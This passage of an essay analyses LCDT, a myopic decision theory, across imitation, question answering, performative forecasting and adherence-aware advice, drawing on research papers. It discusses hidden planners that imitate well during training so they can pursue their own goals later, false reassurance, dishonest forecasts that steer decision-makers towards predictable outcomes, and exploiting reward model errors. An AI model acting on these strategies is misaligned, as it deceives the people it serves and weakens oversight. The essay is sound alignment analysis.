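A robot that copies how a nurse takes a patient's arm has, in principle, an even harder problem than a program that copies what the nurse says. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when a simple imitator copies continuous actions, such as physical movements, its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. They also showed that sufficiently varied demonstrations help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that the error can grow as 2 to the power of the number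 of steps, and proves that predicting the demonstrator's actions from earlier states reduces this growth.

Language models drift in practice as well. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that imitation-trained agents move further from the expert's examples as a task goes on. It proposes letting the imitator begin a task and having the expert finish it, so that the training data show how an expert continues from the imitator's mistakes. For our agent, this would mean asking the doctor to take over conversations that the agent had begun badly.

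An agent that planned through people could limit drift by keeping the patient on topics the agent knew well, which would be a version of the cheating that Xu and Hubinger wanted to prevent. A severed agent can't plan to do this, but it could stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators that can abstain partway through a task when conditions differ from those in the demonstrations. Imitation alone won't produce a suitable stopping rule, because the doctor calls in a colleague when she reaches the limits of her own competence, which don't always match the agent's.

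The severed agent in the Imitation problem can also lose the doctor's tact without any errors of prediction, because it always picks the most likely action. Suppose that at every turn, whatever has happened before, the doctor has a 30% chance of pausing to ask how the patient is feeling and a 70% chance of carrying on with the explanation. Over ten turns, she will ask at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The agent will never ask, even if its predicted probabilities exactly match hers. Developers could fix this by having the agent output probabilities, scoring those against the doctor's, and using a separate program to draw the next words at random from the agent's probabilities.

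### What training might produce instead

All of this assumes that the agent's goal is to imitate. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked Hubinger why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals instead. Imitating HCH would already require long-term planning, so he thought the system would learn those goals more naturally than the idea of imitation. A system trained on the doctor's transcripts might likewise acquire the goal of keeping patients calm. In familiar cases, it would say much the same things as a pure imitator, but it would choose them for their effect. In an unfamiliar case, it might find that a false reassurance calms the patient better than anything the doctor would say.

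Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably produce a substitute goal. He had described only the kind of agent to aim for, and his plan had further steps, such as finding a way to check whether a model belongs to the safe class. Ngo didn't see how those steps made short-sightedness any more natural than obeying humans. Hubinger answered that we already know how to build short-sighted optimisers if we don't mind how well they perform, but we don't know how to build an obedient one at any level of ability.

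Simplicity might also favour the pure imitator. If training picked at random from all the programs that fit its data, and each extra bit of length halved a program's chance of being picked, a program 20 bits longer than another would be about a million times less likely to be picked. A large model already needs some way of predicting how people respond. A pure imitator can use that predictive ability directly, with the details of the doctor and the situation filled in, while a schemer also needs a goal of its own and a way to pursue it.

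But the same reasoning can favour a program that predicts whatever is in the training file, including the typist's mistakes, over one that predicts the doctor. Such a program could behave very badly in a new situation. Current neural networks also don't seem to work much like short programs, so the argument gives only weak support.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation learning against six arguments that it could lead to human extinction. They start from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An imitator that did so would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, and training pushes it to imitate them well.

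One of the six arguments, which is close to Ngo's, is that a system may mistakenly learn to "achieve X in the best possible way" instead of to "achieve X as a human would", because the first is often a simpler idea. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that people's efforts are easy to distinguish from optimal ones. The doctor hesitates, repeats herself and sometimes puts things badly. A system that always chose the most calming words would fail to predict this, and training would correct the error.

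Cohen and Hutter also consider the possibility that a planner hidden inside the network imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. They argue that the planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates. A component that approved everything would do this equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. They add that the planner would have little reason to believe in a lasting world that its outputs affect, since it never sees them affect anything.

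If that is right, ordinary training on recorded conversations could produce something like a severed agent without anyone tagging people or cutting causal arrows. But expert corrections, the remedy for drift, would undermine this because they add the agent's own words, and what happened next, to its training data.

Cohen and Hutter's case is also stronger against catastrophe than against small lapses in consideration, because an agent that gives slightly too many reassurances is much harder to distinguish from a doctor than one that tries to take over the world. If the doctor tells 5% of patients that everything will be fine and the agent tells 6%, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 8,000 conversations from each.

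### Predicting a doctor who predicts her patient

Suppose the next patient is a retired nurse who says he hates being handled gently, and nobody like him appears in the transcripts. The doctor would leave out her usual warning because she would expect it to annoy him. To predict this, the agent has to represent what she expects, so it needs some model of how he would react. This model only needs to be as good as hers, so if she is wrong about him, a good imitator will make the same mistake.

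LCDT permits all of this, because the doctor's words still affect the nurse within the agent's model, just as the simulated Hughs still affect one another. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, for systems that control machines, between predicting the future to reproduce observed behaviour and predicting it to compare the consequences of different actions. An imitator needs to predict a doctor who would compare the consequences of saying different things to the nurse, but it doesn't need to make that comparison itself.

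## Answering questions

Unlike an imitator, which has to match a person's words, an AI that answers questions has to be right. Whether LCDT interferes with this depends on whether an answer can change the fact it describes and whether a person scores the answer.

### Facts that no answer can change

Suppose a mathematician asks for a proof, and a program checks whatever the agent submits. The agent's output affects its score only through the program, without any human decision in between, so a severed agent looks for a valid proof exactly as an ordinary agent would. The same is true when the question is about the past, such as the date of a shipwreck, and a program compares the answer with an answer key. A person wrote the key before the agent answered, so there is no arrow from the agent's action to that person's decision.

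The agent can also take steps towards an answer that don't rely on a human responding, such as running a calculation or searching a database. It would see no point in emailing a historian, though, because it assumes that the email won't affect whether the historian replies.

An LCDT agent loses nothing in these cases. But if the goal were for the mathematician to accept the theorem, an agent that treats the mathematician as unaffected by its actions would have no reason to prefer a valid proof to a blank page, or to fit the explanation to its reader.

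### Answers that a person scores

The two approval benchmarks in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* differ in how the agent gets its score. An ordinary causal agent gives the right answer in both. An agent that treats humans as causally unaffected by its actions gives the right answer when the score comes directly from its output, but is indifferent between answers when a human must read and approve its answer.

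As in the door example, any small difference in effort then determines what the agent does. If the right answer takes slightly more work to write out, the agent will reliably give the wrong one rather than answer at random.

Shimi and Hubinger also tried a variant, Nash LCDT, in which the agent assumes that other agents will make the decisions worst for it. That agent expects the same low approval whatever it does, so it is indifferent too. In two other benchmarks, the agent first chooses which algorithm it will run. The severed agent keeps its current algorithm, but so does the ordinary agent, whose algorithm already picks the best answer.

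LCDT therefore only does harm on these benchmarks. They don't show its benefit, because the human in them approves only of the right answer. A real human may approve of a flattering or misleading answer, which would give an ordinary agent, but not an LCDT agent, a reason to offer one.

Holtman raised the same problem for agents that learn from reward over many steps. If a human in the agent's environment gives the reward, a severed agent rates every policy, including a random one, as equally good. The agent stops responding to its reward and becomes useless for economic purposes. But if the reward comes from a sensor, or from software that processes sensor readings, and the agent doesn't model the reward's source as another agent, Holtman thought LCDT might perform very well. It would also weaken the agent's incentive to deceive any bystanders into helping it.

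This suggests a way around the second approval benchmark. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people would approve of, and use its output as the score. If nobody tags the reward model as an agent, a severed agent can again tell a good answer from a bad one, but it can also exploit the reward model's mistakes. If a confident wrong answer scores 0.8 and a careful right one scores 0.7, the severed agent will give the wrong one, and people will read it. Tagging the reward model as an agent would remove this incentive, but would also make the severed agent indifferent between answers again.

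### Forecasts that people act on

Some answers change the facts they describe. Moore's Law began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target for the whole industry, whose members feared falling behind if they missed it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a traffic service predicts an empty road and drivers fill it.

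*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simple example in which no forecast can be right. A forecaster announces the probability that an epidemic will produce many cases, and officials impose social distancing if this probability is above 1/2. There are always few cases with distancing and many without it. So any forecast above 1/2 leads to few cases, when the correct forecast would have been 0, and any forecast of 1/2 or less leads to many, when the correct forecast would have been 1.

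A severed forecaster assumes that its forecast won't affect the officials. It uses its prior over its own forecasts to estimate how likely they are to impose distancing. If we score it with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for many cases, 0 for few), it expects to do best by reporting the probability it believes.

| Prior probability that its forecast is above 1/2 | Its forecast of many cases | Officials' response | Actual outcome | Penalty |
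|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Distancing | Few cases | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No distancing | Many cases | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | No distancing | Many cases | 0.81 |

Even the forecast of 0.5 is wrong, because there are then certain to be many cases. An ordinary forecaster can't do better. To get the smallest penalty, it also reports 0.5, because a lower forecast is further from the outcome of many cases, and a higher one leads to few cases and a penalty above 0.25.

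Over a long series of epidemics, the severed forecaster might update its prior to match how often it had forecast above 1/2. The prior would then settle near 0.5, and its forecasts would hover around that value. Officials would impose distancing about half the time, so about half the epidemics would produce many cases. The forecaster's record would look excellent, even though every forecast determined an outcome the forecaster failed to foresee.

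The trouble arises because the officials change policy suddenly at 1/2. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews a 1950s result by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after people have read it. Suppose officials tighten restrictions gradually, so that a forecast of F makes the probability of many cases 0.9 − 0.6F. A forecast of 0.5625 is then correct. A severed forecaster whose prior forecasts average 0.5 would report 0.6, which makes the true probability 0.54.

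The AI could improve by taking its latest forecast as its new prior. Over several similar epidemics, it would report 0.6, then 0.54, then 0.576, and gradually approach 0.5625. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar process in which developers keep retraining a model on data that its previous version has influenced. The process converges if people's reactions to the predictions are weak enough.

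### One forecast for each choice

Boeken and colleagues solve the epidemic problem with a conditional forecast, which gives a separate prediction for each thing the officials might do. The forecaster predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. Officials impose distancing because it has fewer predicted cases, and there are few cases. Both predictions are correct. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

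Boeken and colleagues also prove when a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which others but not how, guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists. It does so exactly when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the condition. If frightened residents might stay at home after reading the forecast, whatever the officials decide, the forecast can also affect the outcome through them. A correct forecast may still exist in that case, but the diagram doesn't guarantee one.

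Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster needs an incentive to report it. The usual incentive is a proper scoring rule, under which an honest report has the highest expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report achieves the highest expected score. These guarantees assume that the forecast doesn't influence events.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work to show what can go wrong. A decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. Option A would succeed with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks A, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25, the most that an honest forecaster can expect. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the decision-maker picks B, and the expected penalty falls to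 about 0.19 because B's outcome is more predictable than A's. The decision-maker's chance of success has halved, and nobody tests the false claim about A because B was chosen.

Their general result is that no ordinary scoring rule solves this problem, under mild assumptions that the Brier score satisfies. An ordinary rule here is one that scores only the prediction for the condition that came about. If forecasts can influence at all which condition comes about, then in some situation a dishonest forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one. This is true even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition.

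### Why a severed forecaster would be honest

LCDT removes the incentive behind this result. The following derivation applies the rule to Boeken and colleagues' set-up.

Let c be a condition, such as choosing option A. Write f(c) for the probability of success that the forecaster reports under that condition, p(c) for the probability it believes, and S(f(c), p(c)) for the score it expects from that report if c comes about. Adding up over the conditions, an ordinary forecaster maximises

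Σ P(c | f) · S(f(c), p(c))

where P(c | f) is the probability that the decision-maker brings about c after reading the whole forecast f. A severed forecaster maximises

Σ Q(c) · S(f(c), p(c))

where Q(c) is the average of P(c | f′) over the forecasts f′ in its prior.

An ordinary forecaster can raise its total by making easy conditions more likely. For a severed forecaster, Q(c) is the same whatever it reports, so it expects no gain from steering the decision. It can only raise each S(f(c), p(c)) separately. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, the one way to do this is to report f(c) = p(c) for every condition with Q(c) above zero. (Boeken and colleagues prove this last step for conditions whose probabilities no forecast can change.)

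Suppose Q gives options A and B a probability of 0.5 each. An honest report has an expected penalty of (0.25 + 0.1875)/2, or about 0.219. Reporting 0.2 for A raises the penalty under A to 0.34 and the overall expected penalty to about 0.264. So the severed forecaster reports honestly on both options, and the decision-maker picks A.

If Q(c) is zero, the forecaster's report about c can't affect its expected score, so it may report anything. If the weight is tiny, the forecaster has little incentive to be accurate. When a condition has a weight of 0.001, an error of 0.3 adds only 0.00009 to the expected penalty, and the agent might gain more than that by doing less work. Developers would need a prior that gives a reasonable weight to every option people might seriously consider.

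An honest report can also be wrong. Suppose the chance of many cases is 0.9 if residents don't stay at home and 0.6 if they do, and that a forecast above 0.8 frightens them into staying at home. A severed forecaster that gives each reaction a probability of one half will honestly report 0.75. Because that is below 0.8, residents don't stay at home, and the true chance is 0.9.

The derivation also assumes that the forecast influences events only through tagged agents. If an untagged program buys and sells shares according to the forecast, the severed forecaster can predict how its report will move the price, and it has the usual incentive to make the price easy to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between doing well by learning to predict present conditions better and doing well by steering the world towards conditions that are easier to predict. LCDT prevents steering only when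 it works through tagged agents.

As one remedy, Boeken and colleagues consider paying the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that the two have the same interests. On its own, this would backfire with a severed forecaster. The payment depends only on the decision and what follows from it, so the severed forecaster would treat it as a constant and be indifferent between all reports. Boeken and colleagues also propose adding a small proper score for the prediction about the chosen option. The severed forecaster would respond to that score alone, which would be enough to keep it honest.

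### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A forecast can do harm even when the forecaster has no motive to steer anyone. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to reserve the therapy for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so it has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

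In an invented example, half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive for six months. When the hospital stops giving it to the fast group, that group's survival drops to 30%. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. This rises from about 0.60 to 0.70 after the change, so the model looks better because the patients with poor forecasts are now doing even worse.

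A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, would reveal the change, because the model predicted 50% survival for the fast group and only 30% now survive. But good calibration isn't a sign of success either. In their simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients to whom the treatment made no difference. If doctors use a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and treat them successfully, its predictions may look worse because the treatment worked.

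LCDT would not have helped the hospital, because the hospital's model was an ordinary predictor that learned from old records and never took its effect on doctors into account. The hospital needed to know how long each patient would live with and without radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment, or the difference that a treatment makes. Ideally, they would test a model by giving it to randomly selected caregivers. A severed forecaster would have an incentive to report both figures honestly, but it might not be able to estimate them. If every patient in the records received radiotherapy, the records contain no data on what happens without it.

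### Self-fulfilling answers

In the epidemic example no forecast is correct, but in other situations several are, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the forecaster should give. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could then in effect choose which prediction comes true.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts share prices. If it predicts a fall and investors trust it, they sell, and the price falls. A model whose goal is accuracy therefore has an incentive to choose whichever prediction makes the future most certain. Highly predictable worlds are not usually good ones, and the paper notes that living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

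Hubinger and colleagues argue that refusing to act on forecasts of disaster would only give the model an incentive to look for predictable futures that seem good to its readers. An unwelcome forecast can also still come true. For example, once the model has predicted a fall in a share price, each shareholder does better by selling, even though shareholders as a group would prefer the price to rise.

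Ordinary training gives a model no reason either to account for its predictions' influence on people or to ignore it. The model's predictions never influenced the historical data it learned from, and those data contain no cases in which its predictions should have had an effect but didn't.

In one of the three kinds of remedy that Hubinger and colleagues consider, developers ask the model only about the past, which its predictions can't cause. Developers then couldn't use the model for most forecasting, and it might still distort its account of the past to ensure its own creation.

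People could also ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. For example, they could commit to ignoring the model whenever a random number generator produces a certain value, and ask it to predict what happens in that case. This design is called a counterfactual oracle. Holtman observed that it breaks the first link in the chain from the AI to people's decisions, while LCDT breaks the last. In the epidemic example, the oracle would predict many cases, because officials who had read no forecast would not impose distancing. Reading the prediction would lead officials to impose distancing, and the prediction would then turn out false but useful. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because whoever asks the question intends to read the answer.

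The third remedy is a model that never considers how a prediction might affect whether it comes true. LCDT falls under this remedy because it would make a model ignore its direct influence on other agents. Hubinger and colleagues think that controlling which decision theory a model learns would be extremely difficult. They also question whether decision theory is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions.

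The problem came up again in April 2026, when Arun proposed recursive forecasting. Suppose a model optimizes only for the score it receives soon after answering. It has no incentive to try hard on a question about an election three months away, and may give an answer that only looks impressive. Under Arun's proposal, developers ask the model in August what it will forecast in September about its October forecast. In September they ask what it will forecast in October, and in October they ask who will win. They score each of the first two answers against the next one, and the October answer against the election result. If the model can be expected to aim for the truth in every later answer, its best strategy is to aim for it from the start.

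A severed forecaster could take part in such a chain. It can predict its own later forecasts, and since it treats them as unaffected by its present answer, it wouldn't choose an early answer to make the later ones easier to predict. But Arun thinks LCDT and the other remedies would at least need to be modified before they could be used this way.

In Arun's example of the danger, several AI companies use a shared AI forecast to decide whether to slow down. The AI predicts that most of them will speed up. Each company concludes that it can't risk being the only cautious one, and they all speed up.

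LCDT would remove any motive the AI had to start a race between the companies, but its forecast could still start one. Suppose the companies race with probability 0.9 if the AI's forecast of a race is above 1/2, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 are then both self-fulfilling. An AI using LCDT ignores the effect of its actual forecast on the companies and relies on a prior probability that its forecast will be above 1/2. If that prior is 0.5, it reports 0.55, and the companies probably race. If the prior is 0.4, it reports 0.48, and they probably don't. The likely outcome changes at a prior of about 0.43, and Shimi and Hubinger left open how to set the prior.

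Heitzig proposes that the AI report a set of probabilities computed by a rule that people set in advance, so that it has no choice about its answer. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. The chance is 0.4 without a forecast, but forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be self-fulfilling. Under some simplifying assumptions, the answer is the range between 0.4 and the self-fulfilling value she would reach if she kept asking, taking the last answer into account each time. Here that value is 0.1, so the AI reports a range from 0.1 to 0.4. A variant includes all three self-fulfilling values and reports a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which favours none of them but gives the founder very little information.

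In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training an AI so that it has no motive to influence people, without changing its beliefs about its effects on them. They would train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. The predictor could still forecast those effects, whereas a severed agent ignores them when it chooses what to report. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare to begin with and nothing in training favours them. A separate program, which people can inspect, decides which answers to release. Heitzig notes that this program would still have to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts.

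A severed forecaster could leave this choice to people. LCDT cuts only the links that start from the agent's own action, so the agent can still predict how the companies would react to a number that somebody else publishes. A coordinator could ask it how likely a race is if the coordinator publishes a figure above 1/2, and how likely if the figure is below 1/2. If the companies see only the published figure, the correct answers are 0.9 and 0.2, and by the derivation above, the agent has a reason to report both. The coordinator then decides which figure to publish.

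## Advising someone who decides for themselves

A severed agent can tell a patient what would happen under each of two treatments, because it can make those forecasts without modeling how the patient will react to them. But people often want a recommendation, which helps only if somebody acts on it, and LCDT makes the agent ignore any influence its recommendation has on whether they do.

Suppose an AI can recommend treatment A or treatment B. Treatment A is worth 10 to a patient who takes it, but it is unpleasant, and only 30% of patients follow advice to take it. Treatment B is worth 7, and 90% of patients follow advice to take it. Patients who reject the advice use a home remedy worth 2.

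| Adviser's model of the patient | Value of recommending A | Value of recommending B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 10 | 7 | A |
| Responsive | 4.4 | 6.5 | B |
| Severed | 5.45 | 5.45 | No preference |

The compliance adviser compares A's value of 10 with B's 7 and recommends A. The responsive adviser accounts for the patients who will refuse, so it values recommending A at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 and recommending B at 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5, and it recommends B. With an even prior over its own action, the severed adviser expects 15% of patients to take A, 45% to take B and 40% to use the home remedy, whichever treatment it recommends. It therefore values both recommendations at 5.45. A different prior would change this figure, but the two would still be tied.

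The severed adviser's only disadvantage compared with the other two is that its choice is arbitrary. It has no bias towards treatments that patients refuse. If it tossed a coin, its patients would get 5.45 on average, more than the 4.4 that the compliance adviser's patients get. But if it can also stay silent, the slightest penalty for speaking will decide its choice, as it did at the door. It will then say nothing, and all its patients will use the home remedy.

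The severed adviser also has no motive to frighten patients into taking A. A responsive adviser that cared only about treatment results would have one, like the agent that lied about a fire to get a door opened.

Several research groups have studied what an adviser gains by expecting people to refuse. They compared advisers that assume compliance with advisers that model people's responses, but none tested a severed adviser.

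### Advice that people sometimes ignore

In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) study a person who makes a series of decisions with an algorithm's help. They cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by about 6%.

In their model, the person has a habitual way of acting in each situation. At every step the algorithm recommends an action. The person follows the recommendation with probability θ, called the adherence level, and otherwise acts out of habit. So the person's actual behaviour is

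π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

where π_alg is the algorithm's set of recommendations, one for each situation, and π_base is the person's habit. The adviser looks for the recommendations that make π_eff turn out best. If θ is 1, this is the compliance model. If θ is 0, the advice changes nothing and the adviser is right to be indifferent, as a severed agent always is.

One of their examples can be read as being about a doctor and a new treatment. The usual treatment brings the patient 1 point in every period from the third onwards. The new treatment brings an extra 0.1 in the second period and then the same 1 point per period, as long as the doctor continues it correctly. But a doctor who continued it out of habit would get it wrong, and the patient would lose 1 point in every later period. Each period counts half as much as the one before.

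The usual treatment is worth 0.5 in total, and the new one is worth 0.55 if the doctor always follows the advice, so an adviser that assumes compliance recommends the new treatment. If the doctor follows each piece of advice with probability 0.9, the result is worth only 0.455, less than the doctor would have achieved without advice. If that probability is 0.5, the result is worth 0.275. The advice helps only if the doctor follows it more than 95% of the time, because it leads the doctor into a situation where the doctor's own habits are dangerous.

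Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, an adviser that assumes compliance can do arbitrarily large harm compared with giving no advice, depending on the decision problem. In the doctor's case, the loss grows as the future counts for more. If each period counts 99% as much as the one before, the usual treatment is worth about 98.0, and the advice reduces this to about 80.5 at 90% adherence.

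They constructed these cases to prove a point about the worst case. The losses were smaller in two simulations based on decision problems from earlier research. In one, the adviser tells an operator when to repair a machine. If the operator's habit was never to repair it, assuming compliance lost up to 13.34% of what the best advice would have achieved, but there was no loss once adherence reached 88%. In the other, which concerned drug doses, assuming compliance lost up to 6.52% if the habit was always to give a low dose, and almost nothing if the habit was always to give a high one. The adviser therefore needs to account for what people do when they ignore it, as well as how often they ignore it.

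Finding the best advice turns out to be no harder than finding the best decisions. The algorithm has two steps.

1. For every situation and every possible recommendation, it mixes the effects of the recommended action, with weight θ, and the effects of the habitual action, with weight 1 − θ. It does this both for the immediate reward and for the probabilities of what happens next.
2. It solves the resulting problem by standard methods, as though each recommendation were an ordinary action with those mixed effects.

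Advice chosen this way never makes the expected result worse than habit alone, because the adviser can always recommend what the person would have done anyway. If the adviser knows only the range in which adherence lies, it gets the best guarantee by planning for the lowest value.

The basic model makes the strong assumption that adherence, θ, is the same in every situation and for every recommendation. For a one-off decision, refusals therefore don't affect which advice is best. The adviser maximises θ times the value of the recommended action plus (1 − θ) times the value of the habit, and the second term is the same whatever it recommends. If patients followed advice about either treatment 60% of the time, recommending A would be worth 6.8 and recommending B 5.0, so an adviser using this model would recommend A, as the compliance adviser does.

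To get the right answer for the two treatments, the adviser needs to extend the model so that adherence depends on the recommended action. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest this extension for cases such as drug doses, where people may be more willing to follow advice close to what they already do. The same two-step algorithm works with a separate θ for each recommendation, and gives 4.4 for A and 6.5 for B.

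Even in the extension, the adviser can't change how willing people are to follow a given recommendation, though it can choose one they are likely to follow. This looks like a useful middle way between a severed adviser and a manipulative one, but it works only if the list of possible recommendations is harmless. If the list includes different wordings of the same advice, each with its own adherence level, the adviser can choose a frightening way to recommend treatment A just as it would choose to recommend treatment B.

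An adviser that could raise adherence would also have a reason to do so. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best achievable result never gets worse as adherence rises, and conclude that trying to increase compliance is always beneficial. They don't account for changes in adherence when they calculate the advice. Trust may grow or shrink as people see how good the advice is, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect that finding the best advice while adherence responds to it would be intractable for complicated problems.

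Adherence is also hard to measure, because when the advice matches the person's habit, nobody can tell whether the person followed it or acted out of habit. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) proposes an algorithm that estimates θ by counting how often the person follows recommendations, while also learning the effects of the actions. The algorithm still assumes a single adherence level that doesn't depend on the advice.

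### When to say nothing

An adviser that expects some of its advice to fail may do better to give less of it. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let the adviser defer, staying silent while the person acts as usual. In their model, how likely the person is to follow advice can depend on both the situation and the advice. They also subtract a fixed penalty each time the adviser speaks, because people find constant advice annoying while driving or playing a game.

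They prove that the best policy under this penalty gives advice only when speaking now and advising as well as possible afterwards would improve the person's expected result by at least the penalty, compared with leaving the person alone until the end. So the adviser has no reason to interrupt an expert who is already doing nearly as well as possible, or to advise someone who is doing badly but is very unlikely to listen. In the treatment example, recommending B improves the patient's expected result from 2 to 6.5, so the adviser should speak if the penalty is below 4.5.

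Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulated game in which a bird flies across a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. The simulated players followed advice to climb two squares at once 70% of the time and all other advice 90% of the time. One player always went for the nearest stars, and the other mainly tried to avoid walls. With a penalty of 0.3, the adviser mostly left the star collector alone in the first part of the course, which had many stars and almost no walls. It mostly left the cautious player alone in the second part, which had many walls and very few stars.

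A severed adviser with the same penalty would never speak, so the penalty that makes a responsive adviser selective makes a severed one useless.

### People who know something the adviser doesn't

In these models, people ignore advice with some fixed probability, whether or not it is good. But people often have a reason for refusing. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mention a study of warehouses run by the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm recommended a box size for each order. The algorithm didn't account for whether items could be folded or squashed, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box.

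McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested whether an algorithm gives better advice if its designers expect people to reject it for good reasons. To show why ordinary designs are a concern, they cite a review of 53 articles that compared people with an AI's help, people without it and the AI alone. The people with help did best in only 16.

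In their online experiment, 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants could see which role an applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, one of five labelled A to E. The algorithm could see the type but not the role. All the applicants for engineering roles were good, compared with 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the type alone would get 76% of decisions right. Participants could see a chart showing how role and type together determined who was good, and they could win a $2 bonus for a correct decision.

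McLaughlin and Spiess randomly gave each participant either advice from one of four algorithms or no advice. Each algorithm gives the best possible advice under a different assumption about how people behave.

| Algorithm | How people behave if its advice is optimal | Correct decisions | Recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | | 69.5% | |
| Predictive | They always follow advice, and would choose at random without it | 76.2% | 19.7% |
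| Triage | They always follow advice, and use the role sensibly when they get none | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary Triage | They follow advice except about engineers, and use the role sensibly when they get none | 80.1% | 28.2% |
| Complementary | They follow advice except about engineers, and would choose at random without it | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The Predictive algorithm, which uses the compliance model, recommends the decision that would be best if it were deciding alone. Its advice helped participants, but they did no better than the algorithm would have done without them.

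The Complementary algorithm gives the same advice as the Predictive one for all but one of the five personality types, type E. Most type E applicants were good, so the Predictive algorithm recommends hiring them. But most type E applicants who were not engineers were bad. The Complementary algorithm recommends rejecting type E because it predicts that participants will ignore this advice when they see an engineer. Participants often did, and accuracy was 5.4 percentage points higher than with the Predictive algorithm.

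People rejected the Predictive algorithm's recommendations least often, although it was the least helpful of the four. Choosing an algorithm by how often people followed it would therefore have favored the worst design. A responsive adviser needs to predict when people will refuse as well as how often, and it needs to aim for good decisions rather than obedience.

A responsive model can also overestimate how well people decide. The Complementary Triage algorithm gives no advice on types B and C, leaving participants to decide from the role. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with this algorithm, making only one mistake in 25 decisions. In practice, participants did slightly worse with it than with the simpler Complementary algorithm, although the difference could be due to chance. Their own decisions were inconsistent, so they made somewhat worse choices when the algorithm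 left the decision to them.

McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that people's response to a recommendation can depend on the whole pattern of advice. If an algorithm recommends hiring everybody, its recommendation of any particular applicant may have little influence. A model of how people respond to one algorithm may therefore be wrong about another. How well people understand the algorithm also matters. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 gave at least one wrong answer to questions about how their algorithm worked. The results were stronger among those who answered them all correctly, and mostly not statistically significant among the rest.

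The designers in this experiment knew exactly what participants knew, which a company's designers normally wouldn't. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose a rule for designers who have records of decisions people made without advice and know how each option would have turned out. For each kind of case, the algorithm checks whether reversing one type of decision, such as rejections, would have improved results on average. If so, it recommends the opposite decision, and otherwise it makes no recommendation.

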